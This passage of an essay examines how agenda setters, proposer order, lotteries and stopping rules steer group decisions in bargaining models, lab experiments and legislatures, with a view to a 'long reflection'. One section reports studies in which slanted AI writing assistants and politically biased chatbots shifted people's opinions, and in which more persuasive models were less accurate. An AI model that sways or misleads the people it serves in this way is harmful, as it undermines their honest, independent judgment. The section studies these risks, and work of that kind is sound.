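Suppose Baron and Ferejohn's three members take turns proposing in the order 1, 2, 3 and then repeat. If member 1's proposal fails, member 2 will propose. Member 3 knows this and expects little from the next round, so member 1 can win member 3's vote with a very small share. Ali and colleagues show that this share in fact falls to zero and the first proposer takes everything.

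A short version of their argument applies when all members are in similar positions. Let λ be the smallest share that any proposer ever keeps. The next proposer will keep at least λ, so everyone else together can expect at most 1 − λ in the next round. The current proposer can therefore win the votes they need from members who won't propose next by giving them no more than δ(1 − λ) in total, and keep at least 1 − δ(1 − λ). Since λ is the smallest share any proposer keeps, this lower bound cannot exceed λ, which is possible only if λ equals 1.

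The argument also works without rotation, as long as the number of people members can rule out as the next proposer is at least the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. A fair lot meets this condition if the assembly announces the result one round early. So does a randomly chosen chair who picks the proposers, if members learn the chair's name in advance and know that the chair will choose from a small group of allies.

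In Baron and Ferejohn's original model, letting members amend a proposal before the vote makes the division more equal. But if the order in which members can offer amendments is predictable, the proposer has to share only with the first member in line. Requiring unanimity is more effective because nobody can be left out. If members also take turns proposing and lose little by waiting, the shares are nearly equal. However, a unanimity rule strengthens whoever chose the default, which is the outcome if members fail to agree.

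*One Bite at the Apple* (Kim 2017) examines a mixture of lot and rotation, in which each proposer is drawn by lot from those who have not yet had a turn. Under majority rule, the first proposer then gets the same share however large the legislature is, so adding participants does not reduce the advantage of going first.

### Who has the last turn

In these bargaining models, the first agreement ends the talks, so power lies with the first proposer. Most versions of a long reflection, however, would let participants revise earlier conclusions. If each successful proposal becomes the new default and voting continues until a known last round, power shifts to the last proposer.

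Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) analysed this procedure in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*. Their first result is that if there is a Condorcet winner, it wins whenever a majority of members get a turn to propose, whatever the order or starting default. It also wins if at least one proposer likes it best. A rotation is therefore safe when the assembly is choosing only the length of the wait and preferences are single-peaked.

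The galaxy cycle has no Condorcet winner, and the rotation fails there. Suppose all three blocs take one turn each and bloc 3 goes last. If the default is then a, bloc 3 replaces it with c. If the default is b, bloc 3 can't pass c, because b beats c, but it can pass a, which it also prefers to b. If the default is c, bloc 3 keeps it. So the final outcome can only be a or c, and blocs 2 and 3, which form a majority, prefer c. Bloc 2 therefore uses its turn to ensure that the last round ends in c.

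Every bloc gets a turn, but whichever goes last gets its first choice. An organiser who fixes the order of the speakers therefore has the same power as the agenda setter who fixed the order of the options.

In the main example in the 2004 draft by Bernheim and colleagues, each project benefits one member and everyone shares the cost. Suppose there are five members, and each member's project is worth 4 to that member and costs everyone, including its owner, about 1. The default is to do nothing. If there is only one round, the proposer needs two more votes, so they propose a package of their own project and those of two other members. Each of these three members gains 1, and the other two each lose 3.

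If all five members take turns proposing instead, the group ends up with only the last proposer's project. In the last round, whatever the default, the proposer gets a package that includes their own project and leaves out at least two others. The members left out would pay for the package and get nothing from it. In earlier rounds, two of these members and the last proposer therefore form a majority for removing everyone else's project. Compared with the group never meeting, the last proposer gains 3 and the other four lose 1 each.

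Giving more people the right to propose has thus made the last proposer more powerful, because members can use the extra rounds to strip out one another's projects, and only the last proposer's project is sure to survive the final round.

When members are dividing a fixed prize, two rounds of proposals can make the last proposer close to a dictator in a large group, whereas on a single issue two rounds lead random proposers to the median. According to Bernheim and colleagues, if indifferent voters all follow the same consistent rule, the last of two known proposers in a group of 101 gets at least 98% of the prize. Without such a rule, the last proposer gets as little as half in some equilibria.

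### Hiding the order and the end date

The last turn is valuable only if members know in advance who will have it. In their 2004 draft, Bernheim and colleagues calculated how much advance notice the last proposer needs when a lot determines the order, every member has the same chance and nobody proposes twice in a row. For 101 members whose projects cost similar amounts, their formulas give the following minimum chances that the last proposer gets exactly what they want.

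| What members learn in advance | Minimum chance that the last proposer dictates |
|---|---|
| The order and the end date, with three rounds left | 99.5% |
| The end date with three rounds left, and each proposer one round early | 99% |
| The order and the end date, with two rounds left | 49% |
| Neither | No guarantee |

An assembly could therefore debate for centuries without knowing when it will end and still give one person control in the last three rounds. Bernheim and colleagues say it is easy to find cases in which the last proposer's power disappears if the end comes with no notice at all. They conjecture that deliberate uncertainty about procedure might reduce that power more generally.

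If members don't know who will propose next, they can't be sure that a particular colleague will be powerless in the next round, so a proposer can no longer count on winning that colleague's vote without offering something in return. If they don't know which round is the last, they can't work backwards from it. An open-ended process also weakens a single permanent setter, for a related reason. But Kalandrakis's model, which draws proposers at random, shows that uncertainty about the next proposer is not enough by itself to protect an equal division.

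Keeping the order of proposers unpredictable is hard to reconcile with openness. Ali and colleagues point out that publishing a calendar of future proposers can concentrate power, even though it looks like good practice. They add that people commonly regard secretive institutions as vulnerable to corruption. An assembly could avoid some of this conflict by holding a public draw just before each proposal. The rules and the draw would then be open to inspection, and there would be no list of future proposers to leak.

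Ending the process at random is harder to arrange, because it might leave a half-finished plan in force. Giving participants notice to prevent this, even just a final session to tidy up the text, would recreate a known last round.

### Drawing the outcome itself

If the last proposer dictates the result and a lot decides who proposes last, the assembly is in effect choosing a dictator by lot. Drawing the outcome itself by lot would be a more open way to do the same thing.

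A version of this idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

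They argue that this resists the tyranny of the majority. Suppose two camps have 60% and 40% of the delegates, and each cares only about how close the result comes to its own ideal. The larger camp can ignore the smaller one under majority rule, but under proportional chances it faces a 40% risk of getting nothing. If a compromise would give each camp 90% of what it wants, both have good reason to vote for it, and it then wins for certain. The threat of the lottery encourages moderation, much as the threat of a random proposer does on a single issue.

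The EA Forum post *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* proposes picking a moral theory at random, weighted by its probability, and doing what it recommends. This simpler method omits the bargaining, the part most likely to produce an outcome that many people can accept.

If the three blocs made no bargain, proportional chances voting would give each of their options a chance of one third. The order of the options would not matter, because all three would be on one ballot. The organiser could not split a rival's support by adding near-copies of the rival's option, since the copies would share the same total chance. The organiser could still steer the result by leaving an option off the ballot, but less effectively than under majority voting. Without b, bloc 2 would vote for c, whose chance would rise to two thirds, whereas c would be certain to win a majority vote against a.

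Separate lotteries on linked questions can also produce contradictory answers. The three delegates who disagreed about settlement cast two votes for each premise but only one for the conclusion that followed from them. If the assembly drew lots independently on the three claims, its answers would contradict one another about 48% of the time (13 in 27). Drawing one delegate and adopting all of that delegate's views would avoid this, because each delegate's views are consistent. The organiser would then have to decide which questions a single draw should settle.

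A lottery also has to be acceptable to those who lose it. With 100 delegates, a view held by only one of them would have a 1% chance of permanently determining the future of the galaxies if nobody struck a deal. When a person faces many moral choices over a lifetime, the results of such draws roughly balance out, but they can't when a single decision can't be repeated or reversed.

A group can avoid the risk by splitting the resource, if it can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss dividing charitable donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's confidence in each theory. A proportional split of the galaxies would not be neutral, though. Division was option c, which bloc 1 liked least, and someone who thinks that a rival's use of a galaxy is worse than leaving it empty would see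 a split as one side's proposal.

### Running several reflections

Humanity could run several processes, each with a different order, proposer or chair, instead of trying to make one process fair. If they reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence that the agenda had not produced it.

The galaxy cycle shows roughly how strong that evidence would be. If each group drew its agenda by lot, three groups would all agree by chance one time in nine, and five groups one time in 81. Agreement among five groups would therefore be fairly good evidence that the draws alone had not determined their conclusions. It would not rule out influences that all the groups shared, such as one organiser's list of options.

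Disagreement would be informative too, since it would give people a reason not to act on any one group's conclusion, but they still would not know what to do instead. Three groups facing the galaxy cycle would reach three different answers with probability 2/9 and split two to one with probability 2/3. In a split, the majority answer would look decisive but would depend on which agenda happened to come up twice.

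The groups could read one another's reasoning and judge which process had gone best. That might expose a group that had ignored an important argument or come under a faction's control. But if the groups had ended up with the preferences of the three blocs, their votes on one another's conclusions would form the same cycle.

Groups would be hard to keep separate for long, particularly if the reflection took centuries. Humanity could simulate the groups in detail, but simulated participants realistic enough to reflect on its behalf might matter morally. Whoever ran the simulations would also make choices about these participants' lives before the reflection had settled how they should be treated.

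### Who sets up the lottery

Each of these devices takes a decision away from the organiser, but somebody still has to decide who is in the pool, what the default is, how many rounds there will be and how to combine the results.

A bloc's chance of being drawn depends on how the pool is defined. If bloc 1 persuades the organiser to count it as two blocs, its chance rises from one third to one half. In a long reflection, people would disagree about whether the pool should include children, animals' representatives or digital minds. If each digital mind had an equal chance, anyone able to copy them could increase their own side's odds.

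The number of rounds can matter even more. When the order of a rotation is public, an organiser who decides when to stop also decides who goes last, which in the galaxy example means choosing the outcome. The organiser can do this without changing the order, and can give an innocent reason for stopping at any point.

The choice of rule for combining results leaves similar room for steering. Suppose two of three parallel reflections end in option a and the third in option b. A majority rule selects a, a unanimity rule leaves the default in place, and drawing one reflection at random gives b a one-in-three chance. An organiser who could choose the rule after seeing the results could often find one that suited them.

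Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty in their moral parliament. They leave the choice of motions to common sense and the usual norms of decision theory, and they take the list of available options as given. This is reasonable for one person making an everyday decision, but it would not satisfy a divided assembly, whose members might not share a common-sense view of which options deserve a vote.

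An assembly could draw lots for these decisions as well, but that draw would also need a pool and a rule, so at some point people have to accept an arrangement that no lottery has chosen. Lotteries can still help, because some of the remaining choices have much less influence than the ones they replace. On a single issue, an organiser who sets a strange default gains little if several random proposers follow. Bernheim and colleagues also prove that, with a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, the starting default stops mattering if enough different members propose early enough. In a dispute without a Condorcet winner, however, power then passes to the last proposer.

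An organiser has less opportunity to steer if they fix the pool, the default and the combining rule before anyone knows the participants' views. Doing this is easier for a jury than for a long reflection, whose organisers would already know a good deal about the main moral views and who holds them. They could probably predict roughly which views a given pool or default would favour.

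## Controlled experiments on agendas, proposers, order and framing

In the 1970s, a large flying club planned to decide by majority vote, at a single meeting, how many aircraft to own and of which types. Two members, the legal scholar Michael Levine and Charles Plott, the economist who worked out when a stable point exists, cared about the result and had an opportunity to shape the agenda. They also knew enough about the other members' views to try to steer the vote. Plott and Levine (1978) recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but that members still disagreed strongly about those.

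Levine and Plott first described the case in a law review in 1977. They surveyed the club's members, then wrote an agenda of successive questions, each of which eliminated some of the remaining fleets. The club chose the fleet Levine and Plott wanted. This is a rare case of organisers deliberately steering a real group and then publishing how they did it. But there was only one meeting and no comparison group, so nobody can be sure what the club would have chosen under a different agenda.

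### Voting on bundles of options

With hundreds of fleets to choose from, members could not vote on every pair, so they had to vote on groups of fleets, such as all the large ones against all the small ones. This gives whoever writes the questions a lot of influence, as the example of the three blocs that disagree about the galaxies shows. Their options are (a) to fill the galaxies with happy lives, (b) to leave them untouched and (c) to divide them. The first question can set any one option against the other two, and if the pair wins, a second vote decides between them.

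| First question | Result if each bloc backs the side with its favourite | Result if each bloc opposes the side with its least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Should anyone settle the galaxies? (a or c, against b) | **c** | **b** |
| Should one plan cover them all? (a or b, against c) | **a** | **c** |
| Should happy lives fill them all? (a, against b or c) | **b** | **a** |

All three questions sound like reasonable places to start, but each leads to a different result. The result also depends on how people vote when a side contains both something they like and something they dislike. Plott and Levine modelled three habits: voting for the side with one's favourite option, voting against the side with one's least favourite, and voting for the side with the higher average value. An organiser who misjudges which habit is common can plan the agenda carefully and still not get the intended result.

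To test the model, Plott and Levine ran experiments on committees of students whose pay depended on which option won. They concluded that, "within a range of circumstances", someone who controls only the agenda can control the decision. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

The earlier experiments restricted what committee members could say to one another. This was an obvious limit, because people who talk freely can discover that a majority prefers an option the agenda is about to eliminate. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed a setting that encouraged discussion. The agenda remained a predominant factor in the group's choice, although several theories and some related experiments had suggested it would matter less in such a setting. This result is discouraging because free discussion is the safeguard a long reflection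 would rely on most. However, students talking for an afternoon have much less time to notice a trick than people debating for a decade.

An organiser can also steer a group by delegating to subcommittees. In experiments that Plott and Merlob report in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer did this by choosing who sat on the subcommittees, who chaired them, which options each could consider and what voting procedure each used. A game-theoretic model of the resulting structure accurately predicted the groups' choices, and the participants thought the mechanism was fair. Their approval was a weak safeguard, as in Carlsmith's example of brainwashing.

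Committee members may do little about a chair who visibly uses the agenda for personal advantage. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that vote on a known series of proposals in sequence. Members trade votes, supporting a colleague's proposal in the hope that the colleague will later support theirs. This favours the proposals that come up first, perhaps because those who benefit early can go back on the deal. Chairs who controlled the order arranged it in their own favour, but members hardly punished them because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

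### Where committees stop

McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead anywhere when no stable point exists. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested what happens when nobody is trying to steer the group. Five people had to choose a point on a blackboard, and each earned more the closer the final point was to their own secret ideal. Anyone could raise a hand to propose a point, and voting continued until a majority agreed to stop.

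Committees settled at or near the stable point when the ideal points met Plott's condition. When Fiorina and Plott moved one ideal point so that no stable point existed, committees still generally finished surprisingly close to the same place, even though majorities could have overturned these results. This fits Feld, Grofman and Miller's argument that central outcomes are much easier to reach than extreme ones.

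Other experimenters had ended their sessions as soon as one proposal beat five rivals. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the result in 17 of 40 committees, assuming that members had behaved in the same way. In those 17, at least one proposal beat five or more alternatives but did not become the final decision. An organiser who declares a long reflection finished once a view has survived several challenges could likewise, by mistake or on purpose, settle on a view that further discussion would have overturned.

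Forty years later, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues tested stopping rules directly in *Stopping rules for majority voting* (2018). They put 245 students into 49 groups of five and used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements of ideal points. In each round, a computer randomly picked one member to make a proposal, and the group voted on whether it should replace the current default. Members could not communicate, but they could see everyone's ideal point and how everyone had voted.

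Some groups stopped when a majority voted to stop, some stopped after 15 minutes, and in the rest only one member, the chair, could end the session. Dougherty and colleagues gave this power to the member whose ideal was furthest from the middle. They never used the word "chair" in front of the students, because it might have made the others defer. The table shows the average results for the arrangement with a stable point, which is the middle member's ideal. The chair's ideal is about 131 units from that point.

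| Who or what ended the voting | Distance from the middle member's ideal | Distance from the far member's ideal | Rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority vote | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| A 15-minute limit | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| The far member alone | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

The chair had only one vote in five and no special right to propose, but control over the end date moved the result much closer to what the chair wanted. The chair gained little money from this, while others lost a lot. Under the experiment's pay formula, the chair would earn about $4.20 for a result 80 units from the chair's preferred outcome, compared with $1.55 for one 134.9 units away. The same two sets of averages imply that the pay of the member in the middle fell from about $15.65 to $6.90.

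Game theory explains why the chair gains. The group cannot settle on a plan unless the chair agrees to stop there, so every winning coalition must include the chair and two others. Any point on the straight line between the middle member's ideal and the chair's is then stable, because a move towards the middle would hurt the chair and a move towards the chair would hurt a majority. The groups finished an average of 8.4 units from this line.

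The theory did much worse when there was no stable point. It predicted that the chair would then get exactly what they wanted, because from any other point the chair and some pair of members could all gain by moving. These groups finished 108 units from the chair's ideal on average, further away than the groups with a stable point. Part of the gap may come from how the sessions ended. Dougherty and colleagues had to halt four chair-run groups after at least 80 minutes, three of them without a stable point, and leaving those groups out brings the average closer to the chair's ideal.

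Holding out did not help the chairs. One kept a group voting for 98 rounds. Another passed a plan that favoured her in the first round, then continued in the hope of something better. The other members quickly moved the plan back to the middle, and she kept them voting for 60 rounds without recovering what she had lost. A third chair proposed her own ideal in the first round, won the vote and ended the session immediately. The power to end a session is most useful to an organiser who recognises when the outcome favours her and stops then.

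In these experiments, drawing proposers by lot also shared out power well, but only when no single member controlled when the session ended. If a majority vote or the clock ended it, the first proposer gained no advantage and finished further from the result than the other members did. If the chair decided when to stop, first proposers finished about 27 units closer to the result than the others. Gersbach and Valkanova predict that random proposers will move to the middle when there is one issue, and these groups did much the same with two.

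### An offer with seconds to go

The 15-minute limit gave the groups a known last round, which in theory gives whoever makes the last proposal a large advantage. The first member drawn should have waited until time had almost run out and then proposed their own ideal. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a majority would have gained by accepting, because the starting default was so far from everyone's ideal.

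Someone tried this in only one of the 17 groups with a time limit. The far member waited, then proposed his own ideal with seconds left. Three of the other four voted no, and the group kept the default. One of them wrote afterwards that letting him win that way was "utterly repulsive", and another called the decision spite.

Under the pay formula, rejecting the offer out of spite cost the proposer about $15.60 but cost each member who voted against it less than a dollar. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter is safest when the default is terrible, but here the default was only slightly worse than the offer for most members. If the default in a long reflection were a violent race for the galaxies, people who found an organiser's last offer repulsive would lose far more by refusing it.

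The other 16 groups did not look for the trick. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that members made their proposals promptly because they thought they should. Such a norm protects a group as long as everyone shares it, but a professional negotiator at a one-month convention would probably think of waiting to propose.

### What randomly drawn proposers take

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment up to 2018 on Baron and Ferejohn's model of bargaining with random proposers. Proposers took more than an equal share, but usually less than the model predicts. In a group of three patient members, it predicts that the proposer will take about two thirds of the prize.

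The model gets the direction of the proposer's advantage right but exaggerates its size, so how badly this counts against the model depends on the standard. In the working paper, Baranski and Morton estimated the predicted share directly and found "little support for the theory". In the 2022 journal version, they described the results as qualitatively in line with the model. Groups usually reached agreement in the first round, and the most common agreement paid only as many members as a majority required.

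Diermeier and Morton (2005), in *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining*, tested the model in three-player groups whose members had unequal numbers of votes. It predicted the proposer's choice of partner barely better than chance. Proposers also gave away more than they had to.

Two of the pooled findings weaken the hope that decency will restrain proposers in a long reflection. Experience and communication both moved groups closer to the model's prediction, and participants in a long reflection would have plenty of both. A proposer who can talk privately to two colleagues can find out which of them will accept less.

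A third finding, however, suggests a limit on proposers' power. When a group rejected a proposal, members later retaliated against the person who had made it and those who had supported it, which the standard model leaves out. Proposers who expect retaliation have a reason to ask for less. This deterrent should be stronger among people who work together for years than among anonymous students, though it would fade in the last round, when nobody can retaliate later.

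It also matters who is picked by lot. Baranski and Haas (2025), in *Exclusionary bargaining behavior in 14 countries*, ran the same three-person game with 1,485 university students, who each played 15 times with new, anonymous partners. The standard prediction is that every proposal will give one member nothing. The share of proposals that did so was 19% in Austria, 72% in China and 42% in the median country. Almost all earlier evidence came from the United States and Britain, where students in this study were more exclusionary than average.

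Men left someone out more often than women, and students on the political right did so more often than those on the left. Students who scored well on a short test of deliberate reasoning also left someone out more often than low scorers, by about 17 percentage points before adjusting for other differences, but this gap had faded by the final three games. Baranski and Haas think the low scorers had by then learned to reason strategically, which would mean that practice taught them that the rules allow a majority to leave someone out.

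An equal chance of being drawn therefore guarantees less than it seems to. Two assemblies with identical rules could divide the same resources differently because their members have different habits. Students from one university in each country can't represent whole cultures, but the results vary enough between countries to suggest that American data can't reliably predict how a global assembly would behave.

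Choosing the proposer by lot does have one clear advantage over letting people compete for the role. *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest* (Kim and Kim, 2020) tested a contest in which members could spend money to improve their chances of becoming the proposer. Members spent too much, given how little of the prize proposers kept. The most wasteful contests also tended to produce the most unequal divisions. In a long reflection, factions that had to win the chair would have reason to campaign for it for years, and drawing lots would remove that reason.

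### The order of moral cases

The experimenters used payments to fix the committee members' preferences, but a long reflection is supposed to change what people want. In List's model of path dependence, an earlier judgment can settle a later one, and experiments on moral cases suggest that something similar happens in individuals' own judgments.

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported an online experiment with more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants judged pairs of scenarios in different orders. Some pairs tested the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one scenario,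 the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, they can push a large man into its path.

Most people find pushing worse than diverting, but those who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, apparently because their disapproval carried over to the second case. Scenario order had a similar effect on all three groups, so philosophical training did not visibly reduce it.

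After presenting the scenarios, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they accepted the general principles behind them. The order in which philosophers had seen the cases substantially influenced their answers. Someone who has just judged two cases alike has less reason to accept a principle that separates them. An organiser could therefore influence which principles experts later endorsed just by choosing which example came first.

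Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood replied in 2017 that order effects need not be irrational, since people may learn something from the first case that they reasonably apply to the second. This is a good defence of the judgments about individual cases. It works less well for the principles, because the philosophers had all read the same cases by the time they judged those. If they had learned only what was relevant from the cases, the order should have made no difference.

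In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but the order effects were just as large. They were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, or claimed expertise on it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing with a version of a well-known puzzle about an epidemic, in which a programme sounds better when the description counts the people it saves than when it counts those who die. Philosophers were as vulnerable to this effect as other academics.

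A short forced pause is a poor substitute for reflection, and participants worked alone, so they could not discuss the cases with anyone who had read them in the other order. Expertise may also help slightly more than earlier work suggested. In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

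The size of these effects limits what an organiser can do. In a 2016 review of framing experiments, Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated that about 80% of moral judgments stay the same when the framing changes. If the other 20% all moved in one direction, they could reverse the majority on a question that split people 55 to 45, but not on one that split them 90 to 10. However, the disputes that remain at the end of a long reflection are likely to be close, and an organiser would need to influence only those.

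### Conversation between people with different briefings

Other people can supply the perspective that a lone participant misses. Political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in 2003 using a dispute over US campaign finance reform. Some participants read an article presenting the reform as a question of free speech, and others read one about the influence of special interests. Some then gave their opinions immediately, while others first discussed the issue, either with people who had all read the same article or in a group that mixed readers of the two.

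The articles shifted opinion among people who had no discussion and among people who talked only to readers of the same article, but not in the mixed groups. Conversation protected people only when it brought them a consideration that their own article had left out.

For a long reflection, this makes the assignment of people to groups as important as the amount of discussion. Discussion won't correct the framing, however long it lasts, if the organiser gives every group the same evidence pack or lets each moral tradition prepare its own pack and deliberate separately. Mixing people can only introduce frames that someone in the group has already encountered, so it can't restore an argument that the organiser kept from everybody.

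Druckman and Nelson also found that the framing effects had worn off about ten days later. A second vote some weeks after the briefing would therefore be an easy precaution. It would be less effective against order effects on moral judgments if people had meanwhile adopted a general principle and used it to judge other cases, because they might keep the principle after the impression that led to it had faded.

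### When an AI writes the draft

A group too large to meet in one room needs someone to write down its views. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which an AI system did this for small groups in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model produced many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

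The AI found wording that many people could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms.

In the simulated election, the system used predicted votes to discard almost all of the possible statements before any member saw them. Members could still criticise, but only the one draft they were shown. Whoever trains the predictive model or chooses the rule for combining its rankings therefore holds something close to the right to propose.

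Experiments on individuals suggest how much a slanted AI assistant might sway people. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Jillian Fisher and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with politically biased models moved Americans' opinions and budget choices towards the models' side, even when this went against their own party.

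In a much larger experiment, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So an organiser who chose an AI adviser by how often it brought participants to agreement could end up with one that misleads them.

The effect on a group could be smaller or larger than on an individual. Members who have seen the original opinions can object to a summary that distorts them, and discussion in a mixed group might cancel a slant, as it cancelled the effect of the frames in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. But everyone reads the same summary, so it may mislead the whole group in the same way. The cleanest test would give the same discussion to several AI summarisers with different instructions, randomly assign their summaries to similar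 groups, and compare the groups' conclusions weeks later. A long reflection could run this test on its own mediators. The models in all these experiments were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what a current system could do.

### Higher stakes, more experience and more time

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a century of debate, but existing experiments vary some of the conditions that would differ in a long reflection, such as the stakes. Fiorina and Plott compared committees playing for high and low stakes and found considerably different behaviour. They concluded that we might learn little about politics from experiments in which people had little to gain. Even their high stakes were small sums of money, while a long reflection could settle the future of the galaxies. Larger stakes would give members more reason to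 check what an organiser was doing.

The bargaining experiments suggest that people get better at using the rules with experience, but experienced groups don't necessarily settle where theory predicts. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had committees make many decisions instead of one. When a stable point existed, the committees' results moved away from it over the course of the experiment. Experiments in which committees decide only once may therefore make majority rule look more predictable than it would be in an assembly that meets for years.

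Groups that repeatedly divide money, with each division becoming the default for the next round, also tend to keep the default. Their members vote selfishly and think little beyond the current round. This behaviour would make the theory's more elaborate schemes less effective, because those depend on voters working backwards from the end, and it would give more power to whoever set the first default.

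The greatest difference from these experiments is that people in a long reflection could change their minds and look into how their agenda was made. Fiorina and Plott described their committees as making decisions rather than solving problems. But long processes still contain short ones. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate may take its final form in one night, when tired delegates vote on a text that someone else has drafted and the chair decides when to stop. The experiments are a fair model of that night, but they are much less informative about the preceding years, when a participant who distrusted the agenda could have gathered allies and demanded a different one.

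## Legislatures and councils: what the record shows about fixed, rotating and lot-drawn agenda control

Legislators have had far more time than students in laboratory experiments to learn how to use an agenda and how to resist one. The political scientist William Riker thought legislative records showed manipulation everywhere. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that majority cycles are almost universal in politics and that voting procedures usually hide them. He also argued that skilful politicians exploit these cycles by arranging the order of votes or by raising a new issue that splits the winning side.

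His best-known evidence concerns "killer amendments". Opponents of a popular bill add a popular amendment, and the amended bill then fails. The tactic works only if a majority prefers the bill to the existing law, the amended bill to the original, and the existing law to the amended bill. These preferences form a majority cycle, and the existing law wins because it enters the voting last.

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, moved to deny the money to states that kept their schools segregated. The House adopted his amendment and then rejected the bill. According to Riker, a majority had wanted the original bill, but southern Democrats abandoned it once it required desegregation. Northern Democrats could have saved it by voting against the amendment, but could not have explained that vote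 to their constituents.

*Democracy Defended* (Mackie, 2003) reexamines every serious example of cycling and concludes that cycles and agenda control are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to undermine democracy. Mackie's chapter on the Powell case, *Assuming irrational actors* (2003), points out that when the same issues came to a vote again in 1957, legislators who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did so. Fear of their constituents therefore can't fully explain their 1956 votes.

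Riker's account also requires that a majority supported the original bill, which the House never voted on. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* that other researchers later found the party's private counts of how members intended to vote. The counts showed that enough southern Democrats had said yes, or were leaning that way, for the original bill to pass easily. This supports Riker's account of 1956 but doesn't refute Mackie's account of 1957, since the manoeuvre may have worked the first time and its victims may then have known what to look for.

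Reviewers disagree about the wider dispute. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, found Mackie more convincing on the historical cases than on the theory. Riker's school had searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and, by its critics' count, found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case and doubts the popular reply that deliberation prevents cycles. Some evidence supports that reply, though. Christian List and three colleagues reported in 2013 that people who took part in deliberative polls ended up with preferences closer to single-peaked, especially on issues the public had thought little about.

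### Counting cycles

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched systematically for killer amendments in House votes from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on a final recorded vote, 26 of which it had earlier amended by recorded vote. They checked whether the votes on the amendment and on the measure had divided members along different lines, read about the most promising cases, and judged that killer amendments had probably defeated five measures, including the school bill.

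They expect the tactic to succeed only when the new issue is prominent and easy to understand, because legislators then find it hard to vote against their stated principles for tactical reasons. All five amendments that earlier scholars had proposed as examples of killer amendments concerned race. Delegates to a long reflection could be vulnerable in the same way. A delegate for a moral tradition may feel unable to vote against an amendment that states the tradition's central principle, even when adopting it will destroy a compromise the tradition's followers want.

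Cycles are also uncommon in broader surveys. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) describes a review by Adrian Van Deemen of studies covering 265 collective choices, of which 9% to 10% showed a cycle. The true share may be lower, because researchers are more likely to write up a cycle than its absence. Van Deemen thought there was too little evidence to settle whether cycles matter in practice, and noted that few studies had looked at small groups such as committees and cabinets. In one that did, Malthe Munkøe found probable cycles in 4 of 97 contests over who should become mayor of a Danish municipality.

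The evidence for national electorates is now much better. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of options. Only the 2011 presidential election in Peru produced a cycle, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to match how the country had voted.

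Cycles seem to be much less common in larger groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 votes and 1.2% of those with at least 300. This decline is consistent with the yolk shrinking as the electorate grows.

### What the counts miss

Legislatures rarely hold enough votes to reveal a cycle. Ten options make 45 pairs, but an assembly that matches each winner against the next option holds only nine votes. After the House amended the school bill, for instance, it never held a vote between the original bill and existing law. Leaders may also keep a bill off the floor because they expect a killer amendment, and then the record contains no vote on the bill.

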